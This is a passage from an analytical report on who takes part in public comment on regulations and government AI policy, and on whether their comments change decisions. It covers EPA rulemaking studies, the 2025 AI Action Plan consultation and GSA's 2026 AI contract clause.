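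About 30% of the comments contained specialist material, such as a discussion of a particular provision or a citation to a statute. Among comments from individuals, almost 10% did. Both figures would be much lower if each copy of a form letter had been counted separately. Even so, some people with technical knowledge do comment as individuals, and one of them could make a difference in a docket with few comments.

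The groups wrote about different things. Costs and jobs were the main concern in 63% of industry's points, and legal authority in 67% of law firms' points. Unions wrote most about safety. Individuals wrote about the environment (35%), health (20%) and fairness (12%), and scientific or technical evidence was the main subject of only 0.2% of their points. The differences come partly from which dockets each group chose; unions, for example, don't comment much on wildlife rules. But when Spangher and colleagues compared groups within the same docket, the differences remained, at a bit under half the size.

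Spangher and colleagues take this as large-scale confirmation of Wagner's theory of information capture. Their evidence is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm it. Firms do write in the economic and legal terms that agencies have to address, but they would also do so if they were writing about what they knew. Wagner claims that the volume of what firms submit drives others out, and showing that would require evidence that people gave up.

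The sorting may also undervalue the evidence that matters most in an AI review. If a Michigan claimant wrote "the state fined me and I had reported my wages" without citing a statute or attaching a study, the model would probably classify that person as a generalist. But a few hundred such letters could have shown the state that its software was wrong.

Comments were also spread unevenly within dockets. Among provisions that received any comments, the typical one received two, although the average was 7.8. A long proposal can therefore attract many comments and still contain sections that only one interested company discusses.

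### Petitions, information requests and local meetings

Business does not dominate every open channel. Anyone may petition a federal agency to issue, change or repeal a rule, so outsiders can raise subjects the agency has ignored. In a 2019 article, the law professor Daniel Walters found little evidence that business had captured the petition process. The EPA lawsuits over missed deadlines are similar. Public interest groups seem to do best where one motivated organization can start the process with a short document, and worst where someone has to follow a technical file for years.

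Requests under the Freedom of Information Act show both patterns. Law professor Margaret Kwoka studied the request logs of several federal agencies for her 2016 article *FOIA, Inc.* At some of them, businesses filed most of the requests, and journalists, whom Congress had especially in mind, filed few. Some of the businesses resold the records. But Kwoka later found that agencies with files on individuals, such as the immigration agencies, receive huge numbers of requests from people who want their own records, often because they need them for a case. These people know they have something personal at stake, like the claimants falsely accused after a fraud detector's launch.

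At local planning meetings, the overrepresented group may have no organization. Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer, political scientists at Boston University, read the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston and matched the speakers to voter records. The speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male, longtime residents and homeowners. Most opposed the proposed housing, and only about 15% spoke for it. Most people who would have lived in those homes had no reason to know about the meeting.

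Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 study by the political scientist Alexander Sahn, which similarly found that commenters before local commissions were unrepresentative in several ways, including homeownership. City councils that review police technology take comment in similar meetings. The residents with the time and confidence to speak may be homeowners worried about burglary, while the young renters whom police cameras would record most often are at work or don't know that a vote is coming. This bias can appear without any action by vendors or police unions.

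## Studies of whose comments change government decisions

Counting comments doesn't show who has influence, so researchers also compare drafts with final decisions. Almost all of these studies cover ordinary federal regulations, which have a dated draft and a public file of requests.

### How the comparison works

Researchers list the differences between the proposed and final rule, read the comments, and record what each one asked for. They then compare how often, on average, the final rule moved the way businesses, public interest groups and other commenters wanted. Some score whole lobbying coalitions instead of single comments. Judge-Lord, who traced the mass comment campaigns, hand-coded a random sample of rules for *Policy Influence*, a chapter of his dissertation, to see whether each coalition got what it wanted.

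The way researchers score influence can change a study's result. Suppose a state proposes that vendors of benefits software report their error rates monthly, and its final rule requires quarterly reports. The vendor had asked for yearly reports, the state auditor for quarterly ones, and a legal-aid office for no change. A researcher who records only whether the rule became stricter or looser would count the vendor and the auditor as equally successful, while one who records the exact terms would count only the auditor as successful. If the state had kept monthly reports, a count of changes would show no influence for anyone, even if the legal-aid office had persuaded the state to reject the vendor's request.

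The scores don't show why the state chose three months. Its own staff may have decided that monthly figures were too noisy to use.

### Whether business has an advantage

Early studies found little evidence that taking part gave industry disproportionate influence, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which reviews this literature before turning to comments on AI policy. If that were right, the imbalance in who comments would matter less, because agencies would be correcting for it.

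In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and the law professor Jason Webb Yackee analyzed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the content of final rules and that other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as the business share of the comments rose. If the same holds for reviews of government AI, decisions would favor businesses more when businesses submit a larger share of the comments.

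But 30-odd rules is a small sample, and these rules drew around 50 comments each on average, many more than a typical docket gets. It is also unclear what kinds of requests business won. In the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, the policy scholar Stuart Shapiro looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the policy. Agencies wrote their most detailed replies to objections about a rule's legal basis but rarely changed the policy in response.

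A firm that files dozens of small drafting requests could therefore have a high success rate without changing the policy much. Some of those requests may still be valuable to the firm, since a clarified definition can remove a whole product from a rule's scope.

Business may also do well because it has the information that officials want. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. *Science Use in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Costa, Desmarais and Hird, 2015) quotes an agency official who told other researchers that comments without supporting data were "just not that useful". If officials follow business because it has better data, they will see some groups' problems more clearly than others', but this is not capture in Carpenter's sense unless the public loses by it.

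Smaller groups may be able to make up some of the difference by working together. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar said she had found that agencies change rules in response to interest groups, especially when the comments come from coalitions of different kinds of organizations. A legal-aid office might do better if a caseworkers' union and a disability group also signed its comment.

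These findings are hard to apply to a review that opens only after an agency has chosen its AI system. By then the vendor mostly wants the agency to carry on as planned. Yackee and Yackee's method would detect a vendor's successful request for a later testing deadline but could easily miss its biggest success, keeping the contract. The claimants' side would be asking for a larger change, and Shapiro's results suggest that agencies grant larger changes less often.

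### Mass comment campaigns

In 2015, EPA's administrator, Gina McCarthy, told the Senate that the agency had received over a million comments on its proposed Waters of the United States rule and that 87.1% supported it. About 90% of the comments came from campaigns, mainly by environmental groups. The final rule matched what most commenters wanted, but public pressure may not have been the reason, since EPA had proposed the rule itself and presumably wanted it anyway.

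In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues studied campaigns more systematically, comparing the 1,049 campaigns on 22 EPA rules from 2012 to the end of the Obama administration with 417 individual comments from companies and organizations. For each rule, two people judged whether the final version covered more or fewer companies, covered more or fewer activities, set stricter or looser limits, moved its deadlines, or changed its reporting requirements. The researchers then calculated the share of these dimensions on which EPA had done what each comment asked.

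| | Comments from companies and organizations | Mass comment campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in EPA's written responses | 79% | 81% |
| Average number of mentions | 14 | 3 |
| Average share of requests that matched the final rule | 42% | 26% |

EPA was about as likely to mention a campaign as a detailed comment, but it referred to the detailed comments far more often. It mentioned one comment, from the Public Service Company of New Hampshire on a wastewater rule, 154 times. A campaign's size had essentially no connection with whether EPA did what the campaign asked.

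The gap in success rates is harder to interpret because companies and industry groups wrote 81% of the detailed comments, while environmental groups and their allies ran 68% of the campaigns. Comparing the two formats therefore also largely compares the two sides. When Balla and colleagues controlled for side, comment length and other factors, the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Among the campaigns alone, the final rule matched industry's requests 39% of the time and those of environmental groups and their allies 16% of the time. The researchers had expected the opposite under President Obama.

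This result may understate how well environmental groups did, for two reasons. They were often asking for stricter rules than an already friendly administration had proposed, so the draft may have contained much of what they wanted. Balla and colleagues also coded each campaign's main demand as a single request for a stricter or looser rule, then compared it with how the rule changed on three dimensions. Since 19 of the 22 rules changed in more than one direction, a campaign that asked for a stricter rule could seldom get a full score.

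Campaigns sometimes appear to change government decisions. In 2014, the Federal Communications Commission proposed letting internet providers sell faster access, then changed the proposal after campaigns against it. But the National Park Service received thousands of comments against allowing jet skis on certain waters and never addressed the general objection.

Residents who sent 10,000 identical letters against a fraud detector that the state had already bought would probably get an acknowledgment at most. A letter asking the state to have a caseworker check every match before sending a notice would be closer to the comments that EPA took seriously. Campaigns may still help by getting the attention of politicians, who can cancel a contract, but comparing drafts with final texts is a poor way to detect that.

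### Answers that change nothing

Even if EPA mentions a comment 154 times, its author may not have influenced the rule. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) tested whether citations reflect influence, using 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. According to Tran and colleagues, it found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record that will hold up in court while keeping control of the policy.

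Officials have good legal reason to answer comments. For decades, courts treated an agency's failure to answer a comment as one sign that its rule might be arbitrary. According to Levin (2025), the Supreme Court has now, for the first time, described the duty to respond as a procedural requirement of the Administrative Procedure Act. Officials who expect a lawsuit from a trade association will naturally answer its comment at length, whether or not they agree with it.

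Love's finding undermines studies that use citations to measure influence. Kinnard's *Why Comment?* (2026), for example, measured the Securities and Exchange Commission's responsiveness by which comments its final rules cited. It found that the commission was no more responsive to powerful members of Congress than to others, and more responsive to higher-quality comments. These results are encouraging, but the commission may have cited the better comments in order to rebut them.

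If a third of the citations do come with a change, comments still matter fairly often. Spangher and colleagues used language models to match comments with agencies' replies, and found that agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. They also found that final rules took wording directly from 11% of the comments about provisions the agency modified and 26% of the comments about provisions it added.

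Shared wording is better evidence of influence than a shared direction, because two people are less likely to arrive at the same phrase independently. But these percentages exclude comments on provisions the agency left unchanged, so the overall success rate must be lower.

Federal agencies generally don't have to answer comments on an individual AI system. Love's result suggests that a city that required itself to answer them could end up with long documents full of polite refusals. Anyone judging such a review should look at what the agency changed in the software, the contract or the appeal process, rather than how many comments it mentioned.

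### An audit of single obligations

A rule can run to hundreds of pages, and a commenter may care about only one deadline in it. Leahey therefore argues in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* that researchers should track each instruction to a regulated party separately. Fan and Yao (2026) did this in *Who Gets Heeded?* for 36 EPA rules and 70,075 comments from 2010 to 2022.

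Fan and Yao used software, including a language model, to break the proposed rules into "obligations", such as a pollution limit, an exemption or a duty to file a report. They then used the model to identify which comments addressed each obligation and whether those comments supported or opposed it. They compared each proposed obligation with its final version using a program that scores how similar two texts are, and counted it as revised if EPA edited, substantially changed or dropped it. The software found no proposed obligations in seven rules, which left 29 rules with 12,243 obligations.

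EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that drew five or more commenters, compared with 51.5% of the rest. This difference is much too large to be chance, but it could arise even if no comment had any effect, because some rules change more than others and also attract more comments. Here is an invented example with two rules.

| | Rule A, a major rewrite | Rule B, a light revision | Both together |
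|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily commented obligations that the agency revised | 32 of 40 (80%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Other obligations that the agency revised | 48 of 60 (80%) | 156 of 390 (40%) | 204 of 450 (45%) |

Comments make no difference within either rule, yet the combined figures show a gap of 27 points.

Fan and Yao therefore also compared obligations within the same rule. Heavily commented obligations had 1.54 times the odds of being revised, down from about 2.1 times when all the rules are pooled. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the data are compatible with slightly lower odds, no difference, or nearly triple the odds. The audit doesn't establish whether comments on a particular obligation make EPA more likely to revise it.

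Comments did not prompt most of the revisions, though. Commenters addressed only 684 of the 12,243 obligations, or 5.6%, and 168 of those drew five or more commenters. Those 168 account for about 116 of the roughly 6,300 revisions. Fan and Yao suggest that White House review, second thoughts among EPA's own staff, legal deadlines and lawsuits explain more of the changes than comments do.

Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference to whether EPA revised it. EPA revised 62.3% of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3% of those that at least one supported. These groups overlap, since an obligation can have both supporters and opponents. Fan and Yao take this as evidence against the idea that agencies add up preferences and move toward the larger side. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because they recorded whether EPA revised an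 obligation but not in which direction. EPA could have loosened the obligations that companies opposed and tightened those that environmental groups supported, and the two rates would still look similar.

Among the heavily commented obligations that EPA revised, organizations were the majority of commenters on 87% of those with only editorial changes and 57% of those with substantive changes. This is the study's most surprising result, because it seems to run against the idea that organized interests win the changes that matter. It is also the least secure, because only 15 obligations fall into the editorial group and the difference is not clear within individual rules.

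The result also depends on a guess about who wrote each comment, because Regulations.gov leaves organization names out of its bulk data. Fan and Yao counted a comment as an individual's if its title contained "submitted by", "on behalf of" or "written by", and as an organization's otherwise. A lawyer writing on behalf of an oil company would therefore count as an individual. Fan and Yao have not yet checked these labels against human judgment. When they tried a stricter method, the organizations' share of all comments fell from 28.6% to 14.4%, and only 4 of 111 obligations still had an organizational majority, too few for any comparison.

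The sample probably underrepresents industry as well. About 57% of EPA's comments consist only of an attached file, the form in which many organizations submit their briefs. Fan and Yao recovered 1,634 attachments, but these make up only 2.3% of the comments they analyzed. They also chose rules that attracted wide attention, so the results may not hold for obscure ones.

Changes between proposed and final rules are hard to measure. When Fan and Yao's two human readers checked the similarity program, they agreed with it only slightly better than chance on whether a revision was editorial or substantive. The hand-checked labels cut the editorial group from 58 obligations to 15. Estimates of how many proposed obligations survive also vary widely. Leahey found that a third reach the final rule, while Spangher and colleagues, who studied 44 agencies, put the survival rate at 57%. Fan and Yao found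 that EPA dropped less than 2% of its proposed obligations. These researchers used different rules and definitions, but the spread is too wide to rely on any one automated estimate.

Fan and Yao conclude that the main inequality is in who has the skill to find and contest the obligation that affects them. They acknowledge that their data can't rule out unequal treatment within a rule, but the low figure of 5.6% makes their conclusion plausible. In an AI system, the equivalent of an obligation would be a setting, such as the score at which the fraud software flags a claim. The vendor knows which settings exist, but a claimant told only that the state "uses analytics to protect program integrity" has nothing specific to object to. A late review might still help if the state listed the settings it was willing to change.

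### Why influence is hard to identify

Organizations choose which decisions to comment on, so their success rates may not show how much influence their comments have. A trade association with limited staff will probably focus on rules where it thinks the agency can be persuaded. Its success rate will then look high even if its comments have no effect. An advocacy group that protests a decision on principle, knowing it will lose, will look weaker than it is. Researchers can compare commenters on the same rule, but some groups may still have picked different provisions or asked for easier changes.

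Agencies also try to anticipate objections. Costa and colleagues examined the economic analyses for the 101 costliest rules that agencies proposed between 2008 and 2012. Officials cited more scientific research for rules that drew more comments, White House meetings and news coverage. This fits the researchers' prediction that officials would want to head off critics and lawsuits, although an agency can also add citations to justify a decision it has already made. In the Niskanen Center interview, the political scientist Rachel Potter described how agencies use their control of the rulemaking process to shield themselves from interference.

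Influence can be completely hidden when officials anticipate how a group will react. Suppose officials leave a requirement to disclose training data out of a draft because they know a vendor will refuse to comply. The vendor gets what it wants, but it has no reason to comment and the final version matches the draft, so a researcher records no influence. Influence in the public's favor can be hidden in the same way, as when an agency writes a stricter draft because it fears a lawsuit from an environmental group.

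*Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) followed 125 rules from three agencies from the early 1980s to 2009. It found a good deal of influential participation both before and after the comment period, and large differences in how the agencies handled it. Balla and colleagues and Fan and Yao studied only the EPA, so their results may not carry over to the Department of Veterans Affairs or a city police force.

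The best evidence on late influence concerns the White House. OMB reviews important rules before agencies publish them, and outside groups can ask for meetings during the review. Haeder and Yackee's *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015) analyzed more than 1,500 reviewed rules and found that lobbying was associated with change. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* describes the Center's earlier study, in which rules discussed at such meetings were 29% more likely to change. Regulated industries supplied 65% of the participants and public interest groups 12%. Both studies have the selection problem, since lobbyists may ask for meetings about rules that are already likely to change. Even so, the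 clearest evidence of a business advantage since Yackee and Yackee's paper comes from a process that few members of the public know about.

Past results may also be a poor guide to current practice. Fan and Yao found the link between comments and revisions weakest in rules that EPA finalized under President Trump, though this was only an exploratory check on data that end in 2022. The second Trump administration has since curtailed public participation in rulemaking, in ways that Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) call broad and novel in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*.

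All of these problems would be worse if the review opened after an agency had picked its AI system. The vendor would already have shaped the draft and could keep talking to the agency after the comments closed. If the agency then changed little, a researcher could not tell whether the public had no objections, the agency had ignored its objections, or the vendor had settled the main points months before. To find out, the researcher would need the agency's first description of what it wanted to buy, its later drafts, and a log of its meetings with the vendor.

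## Public consultations on AI policy and government AI contracts

The influence studies mostly cover rules on subjects such as pollution. Governments have also consulted the public about AI, but usually about national policy or the terms on which agencies buy it, and rarely about a specific system.

### The 2025 AI Action Plan

On January 23, 2025, President Trump ordered a national AI plan within 180 days. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for ideas between February 6 and March 15. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 responses after removing duplicates and off-topic submissions. A later request about the government's AI research strategy drew 333 responses.

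The White House published no draft, so nobody can check what changed after the comments arrived. It did not have to respond to them, and it had already decided to protect America's lead in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted about 755 responses from organizations, including companies, nonprofits, universities and local governments. More than 9,000 individuals sent the rest, and nearly all of them worried about AI companies training their models on copyrighted work. Many artists and writers already knew that AI affected their living, but few people know this about a benefits system.

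Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to sort the responses and read 45 of them closely. They discarded 485 as vague, off-topic or unserious, such as "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" They counted 16 responses from the largest technology companies and 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, so the industry wrote less than 3% of the total. Their "civil society" group of 9,318 does not show how many advocacy groups took part, because it also includes individuals, trade associations and companies such as PepsiCo.

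Technology companies agreed on some requests but not others. OpenAI, Meta and Google wanted federal policy to override state AI laws. Amazon wanted more power plants and transmission lines. Anthropic wanted the government to require tests of models for national-security risks and to tighten export controls, while Meta opposed export controls on models that anyone can download. True Ventures, a venture capital firm, called algorithmic impact assessments a "gut punch to startups".

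The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, asked for regular bias audits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wanted notice and comment on the AI that agencies buy, to "weed out bogus products". IAPP did not list that request among those it found in the plan.

The table compares the main requests with the plan the White House released on July 23, 2025, as IAPP and Carvão and colleagues describe them.

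| Subject | Organizations | Individuals | The plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on copyrighted work | Many feared infringement; some wanted room for "fair use" | Nearly all feared infringement | No mention |
| Data centers and energy | Wide support for investment | Some objected to the environmental cost | Investment in the grid and faster permits |
| Education and jobs | Wide support for training | Some feared losing work | Training programs |
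| State AI laws | Technology companies and investors wanted federal policy to override them | Not a reported theme | Less federal AI funding for some states with restrictive laws |
| High-risk uses | Many wanted guardrails | Some wanted strict rules or a halt to AI development | No guardrails beyond further work on standards |
| National privacy law | A frequent request | Not a reported theme | No proposal |
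| "Woke AI" | A priority for only a few | Not a reported theme | A top priority |

The last row shows the clearest case of a priority that came from neither group. On the day it released the plan, the White House issued an executive order against "woke AI" in government. The order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The plan also went further than commenters did on computer chips, export controls and military AI. It called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years, to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation".

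The origin of the provision on state laws is less clear. IAPP treats it as the White House's own idea, and the administration had already backed a failed attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. But the provision also resembles what OpenAI, Meta, Google and several investors requested. The industry may have persuaded the White House earlier and in private, or the two may already have agreed.

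Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, used software to compare the topics in the letters with those in the plan. They found that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development. Individuals wrote more about AI's effects on people's lives, which the plan reflects less. Sharing a topic is weak evidence of influence, since two documents can both discuss security but recommend opposite policies. The White House had also announced its pro-industry aims before anyone commented, so the overlap does not meet Carpenter's test for capture.

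The case is better evidence that a large number of comments is not enough to persuade officials. More than 9,000 people raised the same worry, but the plan never mentions copyright. The President did discuss it in his speech on the plan, but he sided with those who think that enforcing copyright should not hold back innovation. Leaving copyright out of the plan probably suited AI companies, because they could keep training their models while courts worked through the lawsuits. But organizations also failed to get what many of them wanted, including a privacy law and guardrails.

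### What outreach explains

More publicity might bring in people who would otherwise never hear of a consultation. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three governments that put different amounts of work into publicity. The US consultation was about *open model weights*, the downloadable numbers that make up a trained AI model. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, and Colombia about a draft national roadmap. The shares below are calculated from the paper's counts, and the Australian ones cover only the 447 submissions that the government published.

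| | United States, 2024 | Australia, 2023 | Colombia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to comment | Five weeks | Nine weeks | Nine days |
| Submissions | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| Individuals | 73.9% (241) | 36.0% (161) | 1.4% (1) |
| Companies | 9.2% (30) | 23.7% (106) | 24.7% (18) |
| Universities and think tanks | 7.7% (25) | 14.8% (66) | 57.5% (42) |
| Nonprofits | 5.2% (17) | 14.5% (65) | 4.1% (3) |
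| Trade associations | 2.8% (9) | 6.7% (30) | Not counted separately |
| Government bodies and staff | 0 | 1.1% (5) | 11.0% (8) |
| Other | 1.2% (4) | 3.1% (14) | 1.4% (1) |

Australia did the most to reach the public. Besides publishing a discussion paper, it held a virtual town hall for 345 people and eleven roundtables for 204 more. It received about 19 submissions per million residents, while the United States and Colombia each received about one. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration relied on speeches at Washington think tanks and a notice in the Federal Register. Colombia posted its draft two days before comments opened but did not link to it from the call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find.

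Outreach may therefore help explain how many people took part, but it explains much less about who they were. The United States did little outreach and got the largest share of individuals, while in Australia companies and trade associations wrote about 30% of the published submissions. The topic may matter more to who takes part. Many programmers are enthusiastic about open models, and the anonymous commenters in the US consultation strongly favored them. A high share of individuals can thus come from one committed group and leave out most of the public.

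Aaronson and Moreno suggest that a scandal also made Australians more willing to comment. During the comment period, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a program that had unlawfully used automated tools to claim back welfare payments. If they are right, residents may be most willing to take part after a system has hurt people.

Colombia's figures are not really comparable. All 73 respondents answered as individuals, on a form that recorded the sector they worked in, so a professor writing on her own behalf would count under universities. Most respondents came from academia. The ministry had also consulted academics and industry leaders before it opened the roadmap to everyone else.

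The background material also seems to have favored experts. The US notice contained nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Australia's papers were written for readers who already knew something about AI governance.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems fair for Colombia, which published its final roadmap six days after comments closed, with the same structure and content as the draft, and for the US agency, which published a report without showing how the comments had shaped it. The conclusion is harsher on Australia, whose interim response matched concerns with planned measures, including an expert group on guardrails for AI. It responded to suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurers' association and one anonymous individual. But the expert group was temporary, and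 a government can pick the suggestions that fit what it already meant to do.

### Who brings evidence

If firms dominated these consultations by supplying information, one might expect them to cite the most sources. *Honest Brokers*, the paper that reviewed the literature on business influence, tested this on federal consultations about AI. Tran and colleagues started with 208 search results from the Federal Register and kept 40 dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. These dockets came from ten agencies and contained 13,698 comments.

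The researchers then used language models to find every source cited in each comment and classify it as a research article, legal source, government document or website. They also classified each commenter. To account for differences in comment length, they estimated how many sources each type of commenter would cite in a comment of typical length. The estimate for businesses was about four.

| Commenter | Sources cited, compared with a business comment of the same length |
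|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times as many |
| Civil society organization | 2.32 |
| Government body | 2.15 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 |
| Business | 1.00 |
| Individual | 0.62 |

The differences among the top four are not statistically significant, but all four clearly cited more than businesses did. Businesses relied mostly on websites. Compared with businesses, universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate, and trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate.

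The figure for trade associations complicates the result because many of them represent businesses. A company can send a short letter about its own product and leave the legal argument to its association. Counting companies and associations separately may therefore understate how well prepared industry is.

Businesses were not especially likely to cite their own organization's material either. Thirty-eight commenters made 55% of all such citations, and 13 of these commenters were civil society organizations, while ten were businesses. But 64% of businesses' citations to their own research were to papers that had not yet been peer-reviewed.

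The software that assigned organizations to industries was right on 84 of 100 test cases, but the researchers kept only its most confident assignments and coded others by hand. Errors at that rate are unlikely to explain a twofold gap.

A bigger limitation is that the study excluded every comment shorter than two pages, because earlier work suggested that such comments seldom contain much substance. This removed 10,452 comments, or 76% of the total. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of them, and most of the others were form letters. Half of the short comments had 113 words or fewer. Removing duplicates, images, spreadsheets and extra attachments reduced the remaining set to 2,664.

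In the model that compares types of source, those 2,664 comments come from just 26 dockets. Many of the comments the researchers removed probably came from the AI Action Plan consultation, since the researchers downloaded comments from the site where NITRD posted its 10,068 responses.

The filter suits a study of citations, because a 100-word letter rarely contains any. But it would also remove a claimant's one-page letter about being falsely accused of fraud, however useful the letter was.

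Tran and colleagues report little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. Their result counts against one version of that idea, in which firms cite more references than anyone else. Wagner's version was about volume and complexity. Because the study holds length constant, it can't show whether firms overwhelmed their opponents with long submissions. It also excludes appended reports, which may account for much of the volume.

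Suppose a vendor files 60 pages with 30 citations and a legal-aid office files ten pages with twelve. The legal-aid office cites more than twice as many sources per page, but it still has to read and answer 60 pages. If the vendor's main claim is that its own tests found a 1% error rate, it doesn't need to cite anything, and nobody outside the company can check the claim. Uncited claims like this may be the most troubling information in a review of government AI.

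The data also leave out private meetings and the people who gave up before commenting. The researchers say they could not test whether any citation influenced an agency, because many of the consultations have not yet led to a regulation.

### The General Services Administration's contract clause

The closest test is a contract clause that the General Services Administration (GSA) wrote in 2026 for agencies buying large language models. GSA asked for comments on two drafts and then issued a third version, so outsiders can see what changed.

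GSA published the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on March 6, 2026. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) give this date in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, as do other law firms. The draft itself is labeled "FEB 2026", but that may only reflect when staff prepared the text.

GSA released the draft with planned changes to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. Sheppard Mullin points out in *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) that this was not a notice-and-comment process. Vendors had two weeks to respond. The Coalition for Government Procurement, a trade association, emailed GSA its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Unless an agency publishes the letters it gets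 this way, opposing commenters can't read and rebut each other, and Croley relied on such rebuttal as the main safeguard against biased information.

Contractors learned about the draft quickly from their lawyers. Sheppard Mullin wrote for companies that sell through the Schedule, and Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) warned clients on March 13 that they had seven days left. It explained that the clause would set new requirements for AI's origin, ownership, data use and performance, and would override vendors' own commercial terms. The day before the deadline, GSA extended it to April 3 in response to industry requests and dropped the clause from that round of changes, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

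The second draft, dated June 17, was a formal proposed rule in the Federal Register. GSA narrowed the clause from AI systems in general to the protection of government data in large language models. It held a listening session in July and took comments until August 3. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* that contractors liked this draft better but wanted more changes.

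GSA received more than 75 comments on its revised AI clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, by the FedScoop reporter K. Sophie Will (2026), describes objections from Palantir, Nvidia, Microsoft and a contractors' coalition. Many of the objections concerned "flowdown" terms, which a contractor must impose on its suppliers. Nvidia argued that the clause would shut out open models, because a developer who puts a model online for anyone to download may have no dealings with the government and could not comply. Palantir, whose platform can run other companies' models, objected to being responsible for models it does not control. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and said the agency lacked the authority to issue it.

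These two objections conflict, because if neither the developer nor the company running the platform is responsible for a model, the agency has nobody to hold to account when the model fails. GSA had to choose between them, so it could not have satisfied "industry" as a whole.

The civil society groups Electronic Frontier Foundation, Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and Center for Democracy & Technology sent a joint letter. One of their main concerns was the demand that models follow "unbiased AI principles", which came from the White House order against "woke AI". Several companies also disliked that demand because they found it vague.

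GSA issued the clause at the end of September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, compares it with the June draft.

| | June draft | Issued clause | Who had asked for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unbiased AI principles" | A requirement, with a ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" | Mostly gone; vendors must make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity | Companies and advocacy groups |
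| Suppliers that the terms cover | Those in certain roles, such as developing or operating a model | Those that handle government data | Nvidia, among others |
| Government's right to suspend a model | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time | No commenter named |
| Records of how the government uses AI | No comparable definition | A new definition covers records that reveal how the government works | A procurement scholar |

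Industry also got other changes. The clause no longer covers AI tools that contractors use only internally, and it caps what a contractor owes for shutting down a system after a termination for cause at 25% of the order. The terms on foreign control exempt suppliers of fully open models, whose code and training data are public, but not suppliers of open-weight models, for which only the trained weights are public. Palantir failed to get the clause withdrawn, and the main contractor is still responsible for carrying it out.

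At the July session, Jessica Tillipman, who runs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, proposed a three-part test for deciding which records need protection. The new definition uses nearly the same criteria, which is the clearest sign of influence. Such a close match is better evidence than a general shift in industry's favor, and it suggests that an expert with no contract at stake can influence policy through open comment.

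Credit for the biggest change is harder to assign, since companies and advocacy groups both wanted it. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the final terms a significant improvement on the drafts. The advocates still worry that vendors must supply documents on "unbiased AI principles" on request, and that the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause does not define.

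This is not capture by Carpenter's test. Vendors won several points, but some of those seem reasonable, the government gained a broader power to suspend models, and groups that often oppose industry also preferred the result. But the case is a limited guide to reviews of a fraud detector or a policing tool. The clause governs data and contract duties, so both sides had lawyers who knew the subject. Of the commenters in Will's reports, only the four advocacy groups might speak for the people agencies use AI on, and all four are national organizations with professional staff.

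The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a "class deviation", which lets GSA depart from its own regulations before it finishes a formal rule. GSA planned to add the clause to Schedule contracts on November 6, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), another Wiley alert. The formal rulemaking will include another comment period, but as of October GSA had not said when. Before that period opens, agencies will probably have signed many contracts under the clause, and vendors that have adjusted to it will have less reason to ask for changes.

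## Investigations of fake, paid and machine-written comments

The companies and advocacy groups that argued over GSA's contract clause signed their letters, so readers could see what each one wanted. In other proceedings, campaigns have hidden their sponsors or sent comments in the names of people who never agreed to them. A review of a government AI system would be easy to flood this way. Most federal proposals draw ten comments or fewer, so a few dozen false letters could outnumber the real ones.

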